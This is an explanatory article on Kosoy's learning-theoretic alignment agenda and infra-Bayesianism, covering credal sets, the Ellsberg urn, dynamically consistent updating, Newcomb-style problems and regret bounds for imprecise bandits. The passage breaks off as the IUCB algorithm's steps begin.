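# Infra-Bayesianism and the learning-theoretic agenda: why there have been so few experiments

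## The learning-theoretic agenda and the problems it starts from

The learning-theoretic agenda is a research programme in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy set it out in 2018. Her goal is a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and her tools come mostly from learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies what an algorithm can learn from data and how quickly. The programme's best-known product is infra-Bayesianism, a theory of belief and choice for agents whose models can never fully describe the world. So far the work consists almost entirely of definitions and theorems, with very few experiments.

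### Why a theory, and why agents

Kosoy takes cryptography as her model for what such a theory could deliver. Cryptographers prove that a protocol is secure if certain stated assumptions hold, such as that some mathematical problem is hard to solve, so anyone who doubts the protocol knows which assumptions to examine. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), her updated account of the programme, Kosoy hopes for the same in alignment: a mathematical model of an AI and its users in which someone can prove that a given design is aligned, or at least conjecture it on strong grounds. The proof would not show whether its assumptions hold in the system that engineers build. She points out that a provably secure protocol doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. She also values experiments, but thinks that without a theory nobody can tell how far their results extend.

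Steven Byrnes, in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, calls Kosoy's approach "desiderata-first" because she starts with precise criteria that would guarantee that any algorithm meeting them is safe, and only then looks for algorithms that provably meet them. Most safety researchers work in the opposite order, starting with an algorithm that might lead to powerful AI and then looking for ways to make it safe.

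Many AI systems are not agents, but Kosoy focuses on agents because the danона worries about comes from systems that model the world in detail and use the model to plan for bad goals. The remedy she has in mind is also an agent, one that would protect people from the unaligned kind. From this she draws the stronger conclusion that every basic question about agency bears on alignment. She reasons that an AI lacking some aspect of agency that nobody understands is probably too weak to protect anyone, while nobody knows why an AI that has it works, and such an AI will probably be unaligned because alignment is a small target.

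That argument justifies a very broad research programme, but it depends on two premises. The first is that safety requires an AI strong enough to defend humanity, and the second is that alignment is so small a target that one unexplained component is likely to spoil it. Someone who hopes to keep AI systems limited, or to use testing to correct faults as they appear, can reject either premise and treat many of the agenda's questions as optional.

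### Decision processes, priors and regret

Learning theorists usually model an agent's environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward for each transition. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it has seen.

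One of Kosoy's examples is a terminal locked with a password of *n* binary digits. The state is the string of digits entered so far, and the actions are the keys 0 and 1. After *n* digits the terminal either opens or clears itself, and the agent earns a reward only while it is open. An agent that does not know the password has 2ⁿ hypotheses, one for each possible password. Its prior is the set of weights it gives these hypotheses before it observes anything. After each observation, a Bayesian agent multiplies each weight by the probability of that observation under the hypothesis, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. Each failed attempt therefore rules out one password.

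Regret measures what ignorance costs the agent. Over *T* steps it is

$$R_T = V^*_T - \mathbb{E}[r_1 + \dots + r_T],$$

where $V^*_T$ is the expected total reward of the best policy for the true environment and the $r_t$ are the rewards the agent receives. If regret grows more slowly than *T*, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero, and it is fair to say that the agent has learned. A regret bound is a proof that this happens, at some stated rate, whichever hypothesis is true.

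The locked terminal also limits what any such bound can guarantee. With twenty digits, an agent that guesses systematically needs about ten million key presses on average to unlock it. Yet the environment has a short description, and an agent that knew the password could get from any state to any other within forty presses. A short description and easy movement between states therefore do not ensure fast learning, which rules out the neatest regret bound one might hope for.

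Ordinary regret bounds also assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses. When this assumption fails, Bayesian agents can become confidently wrong, as *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) notes. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads one time in three or two times in three. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis and each tail halves them. After 400 tosses, the difference between the numbers of heads and tails will typically be around 16, which puts the odds at about 65,000 to one in favour of a false hypothesis. More tosses do not help, because the typical difference keeps growing.

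### AIXI and what it leaves out

The agenda departs from AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI is a Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could generate. Its prior, named after Ray Solomonoff, makes Occam's razor exact: an environment whose shortest program is $\ell$ bits long gets a weight of about $2^{-\ell}$. AIXI then follows the policy with the highest expected reward under that prior, roughly

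$$\pi_{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\nu} 2^{-\ell(\nu)}\, V(\pi, \nu),$$

where $\nu$ runs over the environments and $V(\pi,\nu)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$. Learning, simplicity and planning all fit into one line. Kosoy lists five problems with it.

**Limited computation.** Nobody can run AIXI, since the sum includes programs that never halt. Capping the programs' running time makes the agent computable in principle, but still far too slow to use. Some known priors allow efficient learning, such as those over Markov decision processes with few states, but they don't favour simple hypotheses and are far too limited to describe the real world. Kosoy wants a prior that favours simple hypotheses, is rich enough to describe the real world and allows efficient learning, which she calls a frugal universal prior. She thinks it plausible that deep learning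 already relies on something similar that nobody has written down.

**Guarantees for the actual environment.** By definition, AIXI does best on average over its prior, but this doesn't guarantee that it will do well in the one environment it is actually in. Kosoy therefore asks for regret bounds or something like them. She points to humans as a hint that such guarantees exist. Evolution selected them for gathering berries and running from lions, yet they can write code and design rockets. The hint is weak, because evolution may have happened to produce a prior that suits this world, without any general guarantee. Still, the range of human abilities does seem to need some explanation.

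Traps prevent any such guarantee. A trap is an irreversible transition that leaves the agent unable to recover from a mistake. Suppose that in one environment, action A leads permanently to a state with reward 0 and action B leads permanently to a state with reward 1 per step, while in a second environment the two actions are swapped. The agent chooses once and can't gather evidence first. If it picks A with probability *p*, its expected loss over *T* steps is *pT* in one environment and (1 − *p*)*T* in the other, and at least one of those is *T*/2 or more. No algorithm can therefore have sublinear regret in both environments. AIXI's hypotheses include every such pair, so AIXI has no sublinear regret bound over them either.

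The difficulty depends on where one puts the uncertainty. If a fair coin inside a single environment decides which action is the good one, the best policy for that environment also gets only half the reward on average, so the agent's regret is zero. The agent's prospects are the same as when it doesn't know which environment it is in, and only the standard of comparison has changed. Traps are therefore partly a problem with the agent's situation and partly a problem with how learning theorists define success, and Kosoy emphasizes the definition. The usual theory assumes that every action can be undone, but some real actions are irreversible. One repair she considers is to give the agent some actions known to be safe, let it discover more by exploring, and compare it only with the best policy it could have discovered this way.

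The other large obstacle is nonrealizability, which means that the agent's hypotheses don't include the true environment. A feasible agent can only consider hypotheses it has the computing power to work with, but the world contains the agent itself and many other things at least as complex. The problem is worse when those things include other agents. Suppose Alice and Bob each predict the other by simulating them. Alice's simulation of Bob must contain a simulation of Alice, who is simulating Bob, and the computation never ends. Giving Alice a bigger computer doesn't solve this, because Bob may have one too.

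*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes the same difficulty without simulations. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in H may itself lie outside H. If Bob uses such a strategy, Alice faces an opponent she never considered, and her guarantees no longer apply. In game theory, the problem of finding a natural class that contains its own learners is called the grain of truth problem. The best-known partial solution, by Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, gives the agents "reflective oracles", idealised devices that answer questions about programs which may themselves consult the device. But many different reflective oracles exist, and all the agents have to share the same one. Kosoy objects that this amounts to central coordination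 of the agents' designs, which can't be relied on among rivals or strangers.

AIXI's reward depends only on its observations, but people also care about things they don't observe, such as whether people they will never meet suffer from malaria. One could translate such a concern into observations by averaging over the possible universes the agent might be in, but a guarantee about that average need not hold in the actual universe. Defining reward over observations also makes alignment hard to state, because two agents with different senses have no common set of observations over which their preferences could agree.

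AIXI measures the simplicity of a hypothesis by the length of a program that predicts AIXI's inputs. Physicists instead value simple equations for particles and fields, and the same physics would be far more complicated if rewritten as a law for the colours falling on one person's retina. AIXI in effect gives its own viewpoint a special place in the universe, which Kosoy calls "Cartesian privilege".

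**Agents that are not ideal.** AIXI is a recipe for a perfect agent with a given goal. Alignment also needs a way to examine a person or a trained network and determine whether it is an agent and what its goals are. Looking for a goal that makes the observed behaviour optimal does not work, because any behaviour is optimal for a goal that rewards exactly that behaviour. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann concluded from similar reasoning that behaviour alone cannot reveal goals, but Kosoy disagrees.

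Expected utility is not on the list, although critics often object that real people do not maximise anything. Kosoy keeps it because so much working theory rests on it, and she asks critics for a better alternative or a concrete problem that it cannot solve. She has departed from expected utility herself when a problem seemed to require it, as with nonrealizability, the problem that led to infra-Bayesianism.

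### The work since 2018 and the people behind it

When Filan (2021) interviewed Kosoy for the podcast AXRP, Kosoy had spent more than fifteen years in software engineering and about five in alignment research, and was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. She and Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, had begun publishing infra-Bayesianism on the forum LessWrong half a year earlier, in August 2020. Their opening post, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, presented it as a way around nonrealizability. A hypothesis may leave parts of the world unspecified, and the agent prepares for the worst in those parts. The post now carries a warning that its notation is obsolete and refers newcomers to an introduction by Brittany Gelb. In November 2021 Kosoy added infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension aimed at the problem of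 the privileged viewpoint.

The April 2023 restatement of the agenda was partly a recruiting document. Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution, but much less sure that it would do so in time. She argued that new researchers could already work on many of its problems in parallel, and she planned to recruit more of them. The output then shifted towards academic papers. In May 2024 Kosoy posted a regret analysis of infra-Bayesian bandits (in a bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs). A more general theory, written with Appel, followed in April 2025 and appeared at the Conference on Learning Theory, and a paper on "ambiguous online learning" came out in June 2025. The terminology also changed, with "imprecise bandits" becoming "robust bandits". A search for only "infra-Bayesian" will therefore miss some of the newest work, including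 the October 2026 paper by Kosoy and Pathak.

The Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), registered in Delaware, now runs the agenda, with Kosoy as its research lead. She is also director of AI research at the nonprofit ALTER and a doctoral student at the Technion in Haifa, and says her doctoral research is the same work she does for the two organisations. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated appeal for money to hire a third researcher, Kosoy named herself and Appel as the whole team and put the past year's spending at about $400,000. The appeal raised nothing on Manifund, the site that hosted it, but CORAL has had other funding. The October 2026 paper, which also gives CORAL as Pathak's affiliation, acknowledges support from the British government's research agency ARIA and the funder Coefficient Giving.

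Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent through SPAR, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors, and published it in May 2026. None of the fifteen authors lists a CORAL affiliation.

Infra-Bayesianism is one part of the learning-theoretic agenda, as the online mathematics reference nLab says in its entry *infra-Bayesianism*. Many people treat the two as the same thing, and Kosoy gave that confusion as one of her reasons for writing the 2023 restatement. CORAL lists three priorities for the agenda. The first is compositional learning theory, which asks how algorithms benefit from the fact that the world consists of recurring parts, and which might explain why deep learning generalises as well as it does. The second is metacognitive agents, which can run programs and learn from the results, and so form beliefs about computations as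 well as about the outside world. Infra-Bayesianism is named only under the third, the theory of how multiple agents interact, where it is used to avoid the grain of truth problem. An experiment on infra-Bayesianism would therefore leave much of the agenda untested, whether the result was favourable or not.

That first implementation came eight years after the 2018 agenda and ran on toy problems. Can anyone compute the objects this mathematics describes, or find them inside trained networks? When do the people working on it expect substantial experimental work to begin? Does the shortage of experiments so far count against the agenda, or is it normal for a theory at this stage?

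## How an infra-Bayesian agent represents beliefs and chooses

An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst case wherever its hypothesis leaves the world unspecified. This rule is easy to apply to a single decision, and most of the mathematics is for extending it to an agent that keeps receiving new information.

### Credal sets and lower expectations

The basic object is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Closed" means the set includes its boundary, and "convex" means it includes every weighted average of its members. For a single yes-or-no event, a credal set is an interval of probabilities. An agent might hold that the probability of rain is between 0.3 and 0.45 and have no view about where in that range it lies. With more possible outcomes, the interval becomes a solid shape in the space of distributions.

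In the interview with Filan, Kosoy used the example of an endless sequence of bits and the hypothesis that every second bit is zero. The matching credal set contains every distribution that always puts zeros in those places, whatever it does with the remaining bits. Filan asked why a Bayesian couldn't spread a prior over this set. Doing so would average the distributions into a single one, which assigns definite probabilities to the remaining bits too. Kosoy's more basic objection is that a Bayesian agent can only use distributions it can compute, so it is in effect certain that the whole world has limited complexity. An agent with a credal set can learn and exploit the pattern in every second bit even if the remaining bits are uncomputable.

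To value an option with payoff *f*, the agent takes the lower expectation over its credal set *C*:

$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_C[f] = \min_{\mu \in C} \mathbb{E}_\mu[f].$$

Under the maximin rule, the agent chooses the option whose lower expectation is highest. Diffractor and Vanessa use the name "Murphy" for whatever picks the worst member of the set. Murphy is only a way of talking about the minimum in the formula. Murphy picks a distribution but doesn't control the outcome drawn from it, so if the set contains only a fair coin, Murphy can't make the coin land badly.

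### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg published a set of puzzles about bets with unknown odds. In the best known, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each bet pays 1 if it wins and 0 otherwise. The probability of red is 1/3. The probability of black is *q*, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of yellow is 2/3 − *q*.

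| Bet | Expected value for a given *q* | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | *q* | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − *q* | 1/3 |

People usually prefer red to black, and black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow. The maximin rule gives the same pattern, but no single prior can. Someone who maximises expected value prefers red to black only if *q* is below 1/3, and black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow only if 2/3 is greater than 1 − *q*, which means *q* is above 1/3. A prior over the possible contents of the urn doesn't help, because only the average value of *q* affects these bets.

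The urn also shows that lower expectations don't add up the way ordinary expectations do. A bet on black is worth 0 and so is a bet on yellow, but the two together are worth 2/3, because Murphy can't make both colours rare at once. An infra-Bayesian agent will therefore give up something to hedge.

The urn example shows that infra-Bayesianism can represent a preference that expected utility with a single prior can't. It doesn't show that the usual choices are wise, and a committed Bayesian can call them a mistake. The argument for adopting the rule has to rest on its guarantee that, if the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected utility is at least the lower expectation.

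### Mixing hypotheses with weights or without

As Kosoy explained to Filan, an infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over hypotheses, just as a Bayesian does, except that each hypothesis is a set of distributions. Its uncertainty is split between the prior and the sets, so there are two ways to combine hypotheses, and the choice between them strongly affects how the agent behaves.

A classical mixture gives each hypothesis a weight and averages. If the sets are $C_1, C_2, \dots$ with weights $w_1, w_2, \dots$ that sum to one, an option is worth

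$$\sum_i w_i \min_{\mu \in C_i} \mathbb{E}_\mu[f].$$

In a probabilistic mixture of sets, Murphy picks the worst member of each set but can't change the weights. A Knightian mixture is the union of the sets, with no weights. Murphy can pick from any of them, so an option's value is the smallest of the sets' separate minimums.

Suppose a friend reports that the urn contains equal numbers of black and yellow balls, and the agent gives this report a weight of 0.9. The remaining 0.1 goes to complete ignorance about *q*. In the classical mixture, a bet on black is worth 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.3, slightly less than the 1/3 for red. In the Knightian mixture, it is worth 0, the same as without the report.

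Aryal and colleagues use both operations in their agent and allow one inside the other. If every set contains a single distribution and all the mixing is classical, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian.

### Why updating is hard

The urn problem gets harder once the agent learns something. Suppose the agent has to choose between betting on black-or-yellow and betting on red-or-yellow, and picks black-or-yellow because its worst-case chance of winning is 2/3 rather than 1/3. Someone then draws a ball and announces that it isn't yellow. The agent can now switch bets and has to decide whether it should.

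The obvious way to update a credal set is to condition every distribution in it separately. For a given *q*, the probability of "not yellow" is 1/3 + *q*, so the new probabilities are

$$P(\text{black}) = \frac{q}{1/3 + q}, \qquad P(\text{red}) = \frac{1/3}{1/3 + q}.$$

Black-or-yellow now wins only if the ball is black, and its lower expectation is 0, reached when *q* = 0. Red-or-yellow wins only if the ball is red, and its lower expectation is 1/3, reached when *q* = 2/3. This reverses the earlier ranking, so the agent will want to switch to red-or-yellow, although both bets would have paid the same on a yellow ball and the agent could have foreseen this announcement when it chose. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency, meaning that the agent's best plan includes an action it will later refuse to take.

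adamShimi (2021), in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, traces the failure to two kinds of information that separate conditioning throws away. One is how well each distribution predicted the observation. With *q* = 0, the chance of "not yellow" was only 1/3, while with *q* = 2/3 it was certain, and after conditioning the two distributions count equally. The other is the value that each distribution assigned to the branch that has now closed. With *q* = 0 all of the 60 uncertain balls are yellow, so the bet on black-or-yellow drew its entire value of 2/3 from yellow. Once conditioning deletes that value, the distribution looks disastrous for a bet that it had treated perfectly well.

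Infra-Bayesianism keeps both pieces of information by replacing each distribution with an a-measure, which consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and a constant *b*, neither of them negative. It values a payoff *f* at

$$a(f) = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b.$$

The scale shrinks when the distribution gave the observation a low probability. The constant holds value already settled on branches that observation has ruled out. Write *L* for a function equal to 1 where the observation holds and 0 elsewhere, and *g* for the payoff the agent would have received where it doesn't hold. The update, before any rescaling, is

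$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \bigl(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)\,g]\bigr).$$

The agent cuts away the part of the distribution that the observation excludes, and adds the expected payoff from that part to the constant.

In the urn, each starting distribution has λ = 1 and *b* = 0. A yellow ball would have paid 1 under either bet, so after "not yellow" the constant is the probability of yellow, 2/3 − *q*. The remaining measure puts 1/3 on red and *q* on black. The two bets are now worth

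$$\text{black-or-yellow:}\quad q + (2/3 - q) = 2/3,$$

$$\text{red-or-yellow:}\quad 1/3 + (2/3 - q) = 1 - q.$$

The second expression has a minimum of 1/3, at *q* = 2/3. The agent again values the bets at 2/3 and 1/3, so it keeps the one it chose.

A set of a-measures like this one is an infradistribution if it is closed and convex and meets a few further conditions. The most important is normalisation, the counterpart of probabilities summing to one. A payoff of 0 everywhere must have a lower expectation of 0, and a payoff of 1 everywhere must have a lower expectation of 1. After an update, the agent usually has to subtract a constant and rescale to restore normalisation, though the set here is already normalised. An ordinary credal set is the special case in which every λ is 1 and every *b* is 0. Diffractor and Vanessa also allow measures with negative parts, but these appear only in intermediate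 mathematical steps.

### What the update costs

The result depended on what a yellow ball would have paid. If it had paid 0, the original choice would have been between betting on black alone and betting on red alone, and the constant *b* would be 0 for every *q*. After "not yellow", black would then have a lower expectation of 0 and red 1/3 (0 and 1 after rescaling), so the agent would prefer red.

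The urn, the announcement and the remaining choice between winning on black and winning on red are the same in both versions. Yet the agent chooses black in one and red in the other, because the versions differ in what it would have won if the ball had been yellow. Each choice agrees with the plan the agent would have made before the draw. The update ensures this consistency, but it has a drawback.

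A Bayesian agent doesn't have this problem. It uses only one distribution, so the constant *b* adds the same amount to every remaining option and cancels out of the comparison. With several distributions, a large constant can offset an option's poor remaining prospects in the case Murphy would otherwise choose, so the constant can affect which option wins.

The agent therefore can't work out what to believe before considering what it wants, because the update itself depends on payoffs. Even the number it rescales by, which plays the role of the probability of "not yellow", changes from 1 in the first version of the urn to 1/3 in the second.

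The agent must also know what it would have done if it had observed something else. Diffractor and Vanessa give an example with a fair coin and two possible environments, with no probabilities assigned to the environments. The agent sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". In COPY, it earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Always saying "tails" has an expected reward of 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.5. Always matching the coin guarantees only 0.25, its expected reward in REVERSE HEADS.

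Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent conditions each environment separately, it is indifferent, because either answer could earn 0. With the constants, it also counts what it would have earned after tails. It would have said "tails", which was worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Adding these to what it can still earn gives a guarantee of 0.5 for "tails" and 0.25 for "heads", which agrees with the original plan. To do this sum, the agent had to know its own policy in the branch that didn't occur and what that policy would have earned there. In a card game with billions of possible deals, this takes a lot of extra calculation. adamShimi points out that the update lets an agent decide as it goes along while still following the best plan, but doesn't solve the problem of computing the value of all the other branches.

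Kosoy's reason for wanting the agent to stay faithful to a plan it made when it knew less comes from learning theory. A regret bound covers a policy's performance from the start, over everything that might happen, so an agent that abandons its best policy halfway through will lose the guarantee. That is a strong reason for someone designing a learning algorithm, but it has less force as an account of what a rational person should believe after hearing some news. A person who thinks that only the remaining possibilities matter will see the dependence on a yellow ball as a defect, and would rather accept some broken plans.

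### Newcomb's problem, with Murphy as the predictor

An agent facing a predictor is in much the same position as Alice trying to simulate Bob. Kosoy told Filan that she regards problems with predictors as a special case of nonrealizability.

The standard example is a puzzle named after the physicist William Newcomb and published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969. An agent may take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. Before the agent chooses, a very reliable predictor puts $1 million in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. Causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already inside. But agents who take only the opaque box usually get $1 million, while those who take both usually get $1,000.

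The maximin rule alone doesn't solve this. If Murphy can fill or empty the opaque box at will, taking only that box guarantees nothing, while taking both guarantees $1,000. To make the agent take only the opaque box, Diffractor and Vanessa use what they call the Nirvana trick. They define one environment for each policy the predictor might foresee, and give the agent an enormous reward, "Nirvana", if it ever departs from the foreseen policy.

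| | Predictor foresees one box | Predictor foresees both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Agent takes both | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Murphy chooses the worst environment for the agent, so it always avoids Nirvana by choosing the environment with the correct prediction. Murphy therefore acts as the predictor, and the agent takes one box. The prediction depends on the agent's policy because Murphy chooses an environment after seeing the policy. No environment in the table depends on the policy directly.

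This seems to assume the answer, since the reward for departing from the prediction encodes the assumption that the predictor is never wrong. Evidential decision theory, which treats the agent's own choice as evidence about the boxes, also recommends one box without needing such a reward. The stronger case for the infra-Bayesian method comes from counterfactual mugging, another puzzle that Kosoy described to Filan. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $1 million, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. A policy of paying earns $499,950 on average, and a policy of refusing earns nothing. Yet once the coin has landed heads, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend keeping the $100.

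An infra-Bayesian agent pays. In the environment where the predictor foresees payment, the tails branch was worth $500,000, and after heads the constant *b* includes that value. Murphy could remove it only by switching to the environment where the predictor foresees refusal, but an agent that pays reaches Nirvana there. The agent does well because its update takes account of a branch that didn't happen. Someone who accepts that paying is right in this puzzle has less reason to object when the update does the same in the urn example.

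If Nirvana is an infinite reward, Diffractor and Vanessa can represent any problem in which the environment responds to the agent's policy, but the mathematics becomes awkward. If Nirvana is only the highest ordinary reward, received forever, the theory is cleaner and fits better with learning, but it covers only problems in which a wrong prediction leaves the agent a fair chance of contradicting it. This excludes Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver finds someone stranded in a desert and will take them to the city only if she foresees that they will pay her on arrival. If she wrongly foresees refusal, she leaves them there, and they never reach the place where they could prove her wrong. Murphy can therefore choose the wrong prediction without triggering Nirvana, and being willing to pay no longer helps.

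Aryal and colleagues avoided the trick in their simulations of Newcomb's problem by giving the agent a table of what follows from each policy. The agent then had nothing to learn about the predictor.

### What older theories already had

Very little of this was new as a theory of choice. Kosoy told Filan that she took the sets of distributions from the field of imprecise probability, though she had only vaguely heard of the idea when she began. Isaac Levi used sets of probability functions to represent states of belief in a 1980 book, and Peter Walley's 1991 book is still a standard treatment of lower expectations, which he called lower previsions. Before the draw, Walley's theory gives the same values as infra-Bayesianism for every bet on the urn. The two theories differ once the agent has learned something, because an a-measure includes a constant as well as probabilities, and an ordinary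 credal set has no such constant.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already proposed maximin choice over a set of priors in 1989, and in 1993 they published an update rule that keeps it consistent. Kosoy acknowledges in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that the infra-Bayesian update is equivalent to theirs. Gilboa and Schmeidler described beliefs as rankings of the available actions, while Kosoy and Appel describe the same beliefs either as sets of a-measures or as functions that assign a value to every payoff, two forms that contain the same information. The functions are concave, which generalizes the point about hedging in the urn.

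Kosoy and Appel added a link to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that act repeatedly and learn from rewards. While the economists mostly asked which preferences are reasonable, Kosoy asks whether an agent with such hypotheses can learn which of them hold, how much reward it loses while learning, and what this lets it do when it faces predictors and other agents.

But reinforcement learning had its own worst-case theory. In a robust Markov decision process, the planner knows only a set of possible transition probabilities and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result over that set. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, Brittany Gelb's introduction, describes decision processes in which a credal set governs each transition, and connects them with stochastic games, in which two players' moves together determine what happens next. Taken alone, one of these processes would be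 hard to distinguish from a robust one.

Infra-Bayesianism differs from the robust theory mostly in where the sets come from and what the agent does with them. In the robust theory, they usually represent imprecise estimates of a model that is otherwise correct. In Gelb's sequence, a designer also uses them to simplify the model, merging many detailed states into one and letting the credal set cover whatever the missing details might do. A guarantee proved for the small model still holds in the full one. This addresses nonrealizability, because an agent can have a correct coarse model of a world it could never describe in full. An infra-Bayesian agent also holds many such models and tries to learn which ones are true. Aryal and colleagues add that robust models usually assume an environment that doesn't respond to the agent's policy, which rules out Newcomb's predictor.

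Adversarial bandits are the other closely related problem. An opponent can change the payoff of each option, or "arm", every round, and the learner tries to do nearly as well as the best single arm in hindsight. An infra-Bayesian agent instead aims for the payoff that its hypothesis guarantees. Suppose its only hypothesis is that arm 1 pays at least 0.2 on average in each round and arm 2 at least 0.5. If arm 1 then pays 0.9 for a thousand rounds while arm 2 pays 0.5, a typical adversarial bandit algorithm will move to arm 1. The infra-Bayesian agent will keep choosing arm 2 forever, because its hypothesis doesn't link past payoffs to future ones.

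### Is the worst case paralysing?

That stubbornness is a small example of the most common objection to maximin, which is that nobody sensible plans their day around the worst thing that could possibly happen. In the worst case, a meteor kills everyone this afternoon, or a hidden enemy punishes whatever the agent does. An agent that plans for such things will spend its life taking precautions or find nothing worth doing.

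An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis, and it weights the hypotheses as a Bayesian does. Suppose it can go to work or hide in the cellar. Under the hypothesis that the world is normal, work is worth 1 and hiding is worth 0.2. Under the hypothesis that anything might happen, work is worth 0 in the worst case and hiding is worth 0.1. With a weight of 0.95 on the first hypothesis and 0.05 on the second, work is worth 0.95 and hiding is worth 0.195, so the agent goes to work. It would do so for any weight on the normal world above 1/9.

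A hypothesis in which the meteor kills everyone no matter what they do gives every action the same value, so it has no influence on the choice. Payoffs have an upper limit, usually 1, so a hypothesis with a weight of 0.001 can change the comparison between two actions by at most 0.001. This keeps unlikely threats of enormous harm from dominating the decision.

All of this depends on mixing the hypotheses classically. If the agent instead puts the normal world and the hostile one into a single Knightian union, working is worth 0 and hiding is worth 0.1, so the agent hides. If the hostile world also reduces hiding to 0, the agent has no reason to prefer any action over another. In one of their experiments, Aryal and colleagues did not assign weights to a safe world and a risky one, and their agent did worse because of its caution when the world was nearly always safe. So the objection succeeds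 against an agent that treats all its uncertainty as Knightian, but mostly fails against one that keeps Knightian uncertainty inside hypotheses and gives those hypotheses sensible weights.

The reply also works only if the prior contains hypotheses precise enough to be useful. The agent with two arms could have escaped its trap if it had given some weight to a second hypothesis, that arm 1 will keep yielding at least 0.8. It could then have tried arm 1, seen the hypothesis hold up, and switched to that arm. Kosoy told Filan that if the real world lies inside one of the agent's sets, the agent will learn this and exploit it. But if the only such set is very loose, the agent learns something true that gives it almost no guidance.

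The theory doesn't determine which uncertainties should get weights and which should be left to Murphy, or which sets belong in the prior. The division is easy in the urn example because the unknowns are given in the puzzle. For an agent in the real world, someone has to supply a wide range of hypotheses, each broad enough to be true but specific enough to be useful for choosing actions. Finding them is the infra-Bayesian version of the search for a frugal universal prior, which nobody has found yet.

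## What has been proved about learning, and what it would cost to compute

A regret bound limits how much reward an agent loses while it learns, but not how long it has to compute before each action. Researchers have proved several regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents, so a good deal is known about how much data such an agent needs, but very little about whether anyone could run one on a problem large enough to be interesting. This uncertainty about computation is the main technical reason for the lack of experiments.

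### Bandits with credal sets

In the simplest setting, the agent faces the same set of options, or arms, on every round. Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), attaches a credal set to each arm. The agent picks an arm *x*, Murphy picks a distribution from that arm's credal set, and the agent observes an outcome *y* drawn from it. A known function *r*(*x*, *y*) gives the reward. Murphy can pick a different distribution each round and can react to everything that has happened, including the arm the agent just chose.

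The agent has a class of hypotheses, each of which assigns a credal set to every arm, but it doesn't know which hypothesis is true. If the true one assigns the sets $C(x)$, regret over *N* rounds is

$$N \cdot \max_x \min_{\mu \in C(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \min_{\text{Murphy}} \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{n=1}^{N} r(x_n,y_n)\Bigr].$$

The first term is the reward an agent could guarantee if it knew the credal sets. The second is the learner's reward when Murphy makes that reward as low as possible.

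One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. One road runs from a residential area to the beach, another from the same area to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The average number of trips on the third road and the average number of leisure trips are constant but unknown. The split between beach and cinema can change with the weather, the films or the lights themselves, and drivers may switch abruptly when a red light gets slightly longer. Ordinary bandit algorithms need a fixed payoff distribution for each setting of the lights. Adversarial ones tolerate changing payoffs, but with infinitely many settings they need the payoff to vary smoothly from one setting to the next. Kosoy's agent learns the two averages and plans for the worst possible split.

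To prove a bound, she has to restrict the hypotheses. Each credal set may constrain only the average outcome, and only through linear equations

$$F(x, \theta, \mathbb{E}[y]) = 0,$$

where θ is the vector of unknown parameters and *F* is linear in θ and in the outcome. The reward must also be a convex function of the outcome that doesn't change too steeply. Requiring equations excludes some very natural hypotheses. "This arm pays at least 0.5 on average" is an inequality, so the theorem doesn't cover it if the agent sees only its reward.

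### How the algorithm works

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB ("imprecise upper confidence bound"), adapts the standard idea from bandit theory of acting on the most favourable hypothesis that the data still allow. The agent does well if that hypothesis is right, and acting on it tends to expose the error if it's wrong.

1. Start with a set of candidates that contains every hypothesis.
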